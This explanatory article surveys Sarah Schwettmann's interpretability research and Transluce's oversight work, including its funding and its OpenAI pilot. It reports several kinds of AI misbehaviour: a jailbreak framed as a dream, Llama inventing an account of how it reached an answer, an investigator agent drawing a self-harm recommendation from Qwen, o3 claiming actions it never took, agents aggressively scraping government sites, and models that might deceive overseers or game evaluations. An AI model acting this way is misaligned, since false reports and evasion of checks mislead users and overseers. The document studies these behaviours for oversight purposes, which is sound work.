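Other mistakes came from the image editor, which sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture. MAIA could then draw conclusions from an experiment that had not gone as planned. The team said that MAIA still needed human supervision, and warned that "absence of evidence (from MAIA) is not evidence of absence". If MAIA finds no bias in a network, that is therefore weak evidence that the network is fair.

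Rott Shaham, Andreas and Torralba continued this work in the two follow-up papers below, which Schwettmann did not co-author. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) added a check on the agent's conclusions. Its agent, SAIA, looks for features that a vision model relies on to recognise an object. In one example, SAIA concluded that a vision model recognises teddy bears more readily in educational settings. A separate language model then wrote prompts for teddy bears inside and outside such settings, and SAIA compared the vision model's scores on the resulting images. The highest scores went to images of a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA revised its conclusion and ran more experiments.

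The team tested SAIA on 130 models it had built to depend on a known feature, such as a beach behind a bird. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools. SAIA uses a very similar measure to decide when to stop, so some improvement was to be expected. But SAIA still did better when the team ran ten MAIA-style agents on each model and kept the conclusion that scored best, so selection alone does not explain its advantage.

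When a model responded fully only if two features were both present, SAIA found both features in 80% of cases, while the MAIA-style agent never found both. When either feature was enough, SAIA found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it tended to stop after finding one. There were only five models of each kind. SAIA also did worse on models with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that worked best when men wore the apron. Li and colleagues thought this was probably due to confirmation bias from the language model's own expectations. This matters for auditing because the faults people most need help finding are often ones they would not expect.

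Other researchers have adapted MAIA. *AnyBottle* (2026) labels visual concepts using a version with shorter instructions for models that run locally. The agent must conclude after 25 rounds, and its instructions recommend one to three prompts or edits at a time. Small experiments take less computation, but Rott Shaham and colleagues had listed small samples among the common causes of MAIA's errors.

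The most serious doubts concern how researchers evaluate these agents. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits, which are groups of components in a language model that carry out a task together. One such task is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The team compared the agent's explanations of six circuits with those human researchers had published. The agent did fairly well, using about 14 tool calls per component, but Claude did about as well when it was given one fixed batch of results and could not run its own experiments.

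The experiments may still have been useful, because the published explanations used to grade the agent were a poor standard. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token (a word or part of a word). When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this component more accurately than the original researchers would have lost marks.

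Claude could also list the components of at least one circuit and their roles from memory. To test whether it was relying on memory, the team mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Claude's accuracy dropped substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. Claude was therefore using the evidence to some extent, but it may also have relied on memory or been good at interpreting noisy data. Memorization is less of a problem for FIND because researchers can generate new functions that no model has seen.

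Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no human answers. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so the team judged an agent's grouping of components by the effect of such swaps. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human experts' between 0.02 and 0.21. The team called the test a proof of concept. It can show that an agent has grouped the right components together, but an agent that gave the wrong description of what they do could get the same score.

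## Co-founding Transluce and her present role

Schwettmann founded Transluce with Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches statistics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's profile, Steinhardt earned his doctorate at Stanford and has been a research scientist at OpenAI. The founders' letter and the lab's first three reports are all dated 23 October 2024 in Transluce's *Research* list. Neil Chowdhury, who had collaborated with Schwettmann at MIT on multimodal neurons and FIND, joined the founding team after working on safety at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Neil Chowdhury*.

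In mid-2026 MATS listed Steinhardt as chief executive and Schwettmann as co-founder and chief scientist. Her MATS biography also calls her a research scientist at CSAIL with the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, but it is probably old. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a course page online in June 2026, describes her as "formerly of MIT". Her posts at MIT and Transluce seem to have overlapped for a while, since MIT News used her MIT title when it summarised a *Wired* article by Steven Levy about the strange behaviour of AI agents. Levy wrote that she had co-founded Transluce "to further study such phenomena".

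### The founders' argument

In Transluce's launch letter, signed "Jacob and Sarah", the founders wrote that even experts cannot reliably predict what AI systems will do, and that people are adopting AI faster than any other technology in recent memory. They argued that the public should be part of the discussion about how to decide whether a model is safe to release, because the consequences affect everyone.

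The founders then explained why people need AI's help to understand models. A model's activations fill megabytes, its possible inputs are endless, and its training data is on the scale of the internet, so people can examine very little by hand. But this abundance of data can also be used to train AI agents that explain models to people. The founders cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods which use more computation tend to beat methods that experts design by hand. Schwettmann had already taken this view of her own research in her 2024 profile for Rising Stars in EECS, where she described developing techniques "that improve as models themselves improve".

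The founders argue for openness because a company that profits from releasing a model has a conflict of interest and should not be the main judge of its safety, so outsiders need tools they can run and check. They planned to publish their tools, apply them first to models whose weights anyone can download, and let others look for faults. They would then work with AI companies and governments to bring internal assessments up to the same standard.

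The conflict of interest is a strong argument for independent evaluators, but it does not show that their tools must be public, since a confidential auditor could be independent too. The better argument for openness is that agents such as MAIA make errors, so nobody should rely on an AI-written explanation until other people have tried to find mistakes in it.

Schwettmann had earlier supported more direct public involvement in AI. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023), which she co-wrote with Nicholas Vincent, David Bau and Joshua Tan, argued for public AI, meaning models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. Transluce has the narrower aim of opening the models that companies build to public inspection.

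In her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025), Schwettmann argued that training a model to match human preferences is not enough, because someone must keep measuring how close the deployed system is to failing. Researchers need a precise definition of the behaviour they are looking for, which is hard when people disagree even about what counts as sycophancy (being too ready to flatter or agree with users). Transluce's tool Docent turns a rough description into a detailed rubric. Researchers can then train an "investigator agent" to find situations where the behaviour occurs, and vary the details to see which matter. One of these agents, playing an anxious and depressed user, found a prompt that led the open model Qwen to recommend self-harm.

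Schwettmann described that behaviour as rare and pointed out that finding such situations does not show how likely they are in the real world. To estimate that, researchers need either data from real users, which the companies hold, or realistic simulations of those users.

### Describing every neuron in a language model

One of the tools Transluce released at its launch applied MILAN's task, describing single neurons in words, to a language model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. (MLP layers are the parts of the network that process each token separately.) Schwettmann is the last of the paper's six authors, and she and Dami Choi are the two contacts for the work.

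An explainer model, GPT-4o-mini, reads 10 to 20 of the text excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, with the activating words highlighted, and proposes a description. It repeats this many times with different excerpts. A second model, the simulator, reads each description and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to every token in 25 new excerpts, 20 that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. The description's score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

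r(h) = corr(σ(d | h), φ(d))

Here h is the description, φ(d) is the neuron's activations on the excerpts d, and σ(d | h) is the simulator's prediction of them. The random excerpts lower the scores of vague descriptions, which would lead the simulator to predict activity almost everywhere. For one neuron, a description mentioning technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, one about capital letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28, and one listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

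Generating and scoring so many candidates is expensive, so the team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. The original model would have needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match 50 from the tuned one. The team built the database with the tuned model, at 25 attempts per neuron. They then used descriptions of 8,000 neurons to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer, which scored slightly higher than the tuned GPT-4o-mini. The database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

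On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert, who was one of the authors, wrote about three descriptions per neuron, while the machine had 25 attempts. The simulator had also learned from machine-written descriptions. With a simulator that had no such training, the averages were closer, at 0.38 and 0.34, and the machine did better on 65 neurons instead of 75. By this measure, the automatic descriptions are therefore about as good as an expert's. They are still very useful because the expert took 3.6 minutes per neuron and would have needed more than 27,000 hours to describe every neuron in the model.

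The measure has the same weakness as MILAN, since most of the excerpts activate the neuron strongly. Choi and colleagues found that the neurons that matter for a particular behaviour sometimes activate more moderately, and the descriptions may not cover those activations. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

Even with a description of every neuron, someone still has to interpret the active ones together. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, instead trained a system to answer questions about a model from its activations. Schwettmann is the fourth of the five authors. They argued that agents like MAIA are limited by their use of general-purpose models not trained for interpretability. Predicting a model's behaviour is a natural way to train a specialised system, because researchers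 can check every prediction against what the model does. The essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* presents this approach as an alternative to judging interpretability by measurable safety tasks and to seeking a complete, bottom-up understanding of a network.

The system consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads activations from about halfway through the model under study, again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each token these form a list, a, of 4,096 numbers. The encoder compares the list with 32,768 learned directions, which the team calls concepts, keeps the 16 strongest and sets the rest to zero. It then converts the result into a form that the decoder can read:

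a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

W_enc, W_emb and b are learned during training. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives only a′ and a question, not the original activations, and answers in words. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the 16 concepts have to be useful for many different questions. People can also inspect them, because the team labelled every concept using the 2024 description method.

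The team trained the encoder and decoder on 48-token passages of web text, without human labels. Llama processed the first 32 tokens, the encoder compressed Llama's activations for the last 16 of those, and the decoder predicted the 16 tokens that followed. The team then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about Llama's assumptions about a user, such as their job or marital status.

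Huang and colleagues tested the decoder on cases in which a model's own account is unreliable. They asked Llama for large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a mathematical trick. The decoder was much better at revealing the shortcut. They also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give instructions it would normally refuse. When the prompt disguised the request as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50% of the time from the prompt's activations alone, while every other method scored below 30%.

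The 16-concept limit also makes the decoder less accurate on some tasks. On another jailbreak, the decoder's success more than tripled when the team removed the limit and gave it the full activations, and this unrestricted version was also the best at revealing hints. But the limit lets a person trace an answer to a few concepts, so the most accurate version on these tasks was also the hardest to check. Training with the limit seems to help even if researchers remove it later, since a decoder of the same design trained without it generally did worse.

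More training data improved the limited version, which began to reveal hints only after 72 million tokens. But the concepts got little easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens, and sparse autoencoders that kept 50 features per token overtook them.

The team also used the concepts to check surprising answers from the decoder. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety. But when the team asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts, which Huang and colleagues regarded as independent evidence for the decoder's answer. This evidence is weak because the label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active in many harmless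 requests too.

A second example is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the team asked the decoder what else the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Kevin Meng and colleagues at Transluce had already corrected the error in 2024 by suppressing neurons related to dates, so there is evidence both that the model represents dates and that they influence its answer.

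### The lab's work in 2026

Transluce's work became much broader in 2026. In July, its *Foundation Models for Oversight* set out a plan to write about 100,000 experiments on a model as Python programs, run each with about 10,000 inputs, and train another model, which the lab calls an "Oversight Foundation Model", to predict the results. Steinhardt (2026), in *Oversight Foundation Models*, said that people would ideally be able to ask such a model whether another model has an objective that it would not admit to. In August, Transluce published a mental health evaluation based on more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants. Newer models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of simulated conversations, compared with 69 to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o. However, the newer models would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the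 user's own suicide. From September, Transluce published investigations of incidents, including one in which AI agents appeared to use aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites. On 13 November it announced a six-week pilot to assess OpenAI's alignment evaluations. The lab issued the mental health evaluation and the pilot's terms under its own name, so they do not show what Schwettmann contributed.

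### Gamed metrics and dependence on AI companies

One reader of the founders' letter objected that "the public will Goodhart any metric you hand over to it". Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. A company can train its model to pass a published test, and the model may still behave badly elsewhere. The reader noted that if Transluce offered evaluation as a service, it would know how many attempts each company had made.

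The mental health evaluation is exposed to this problem. Transluce released the simulated users, the scoring rubrics and the transcripts, so outsiders can check its automated judges, but companies can also train on the material. Investigator agents partly address this because they can search for new situations, so a company cannot simply prepare for a fixed list. But if a company also uses the investigators in training, its model may learn to behave well only in the kinds of situation they tend to find.

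Readers raised a related worry about *Oversight Assistants Turning Compute into Understanding*, a Transluce post from January 2026. One reply was that oversight models can be much smaller than the models they examine, which makes them less likely to develop strange properties. That is a reason to trust the overseer, but the model being examined could still learn to deceive it.

The second objection is that Transluce depends on the people and companies it evaluates. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations from the employees' personal holdings, and no revenue came directly from AI developers. The policy forbids funding that would give a donor editorial control or rule out any area of research. Transluce must publish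 these percentages every year and disclose any paid evaluations. It had carried out none by November. It holds no equity in AI developers. Nobody who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, may evaluate that developer's systems.

These safeguards handle individual conflicts of interest well, but are weaker on conflicts that affect the whole lab. The policy doesn't limit the share of revenue that can come from developers' employees. When that share is 38%, everyone at the lab depends partly on those donors, so recusing one person doesn't remove the conflict. Even donors who can't dictate a finding can stop giving. The 38% also leaves out any donations from former employees who still own shares, because the policy counts people as developer employees only if they worked for the company when they gave.

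In a late 2025 fundraising appeal, Transluce said it hoped to build its earned revenue, then about 20% of its funding, into a sustainable business. That would make it less reliant on donors, but the policy allows it to sell evaluations to AI developers, which could make it depend more directly on them. The policy follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group Transluce established.

Transluce also needs access that only the companies can give. For the mental health evaluation, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real people use their chatbots. The OpenAI pilot depends on the company much more. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December studying a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI is covering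 the computing costs but not paying for the work. It must approve the staff, decides whether to grant any further access they request, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

In return, Transluce has editorial control of its report and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. It can also disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will give the unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

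OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR as the other assessors in the programme. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow access and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

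Transluce has published unwelcome findings about OpenAI before. When it tested the company's o3 model before its release in 2025, it reported that o3 persistently claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. But Transluce now hopes to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access that OpenAI has yet to finalise, and a harsh first report could put those plans at risk.
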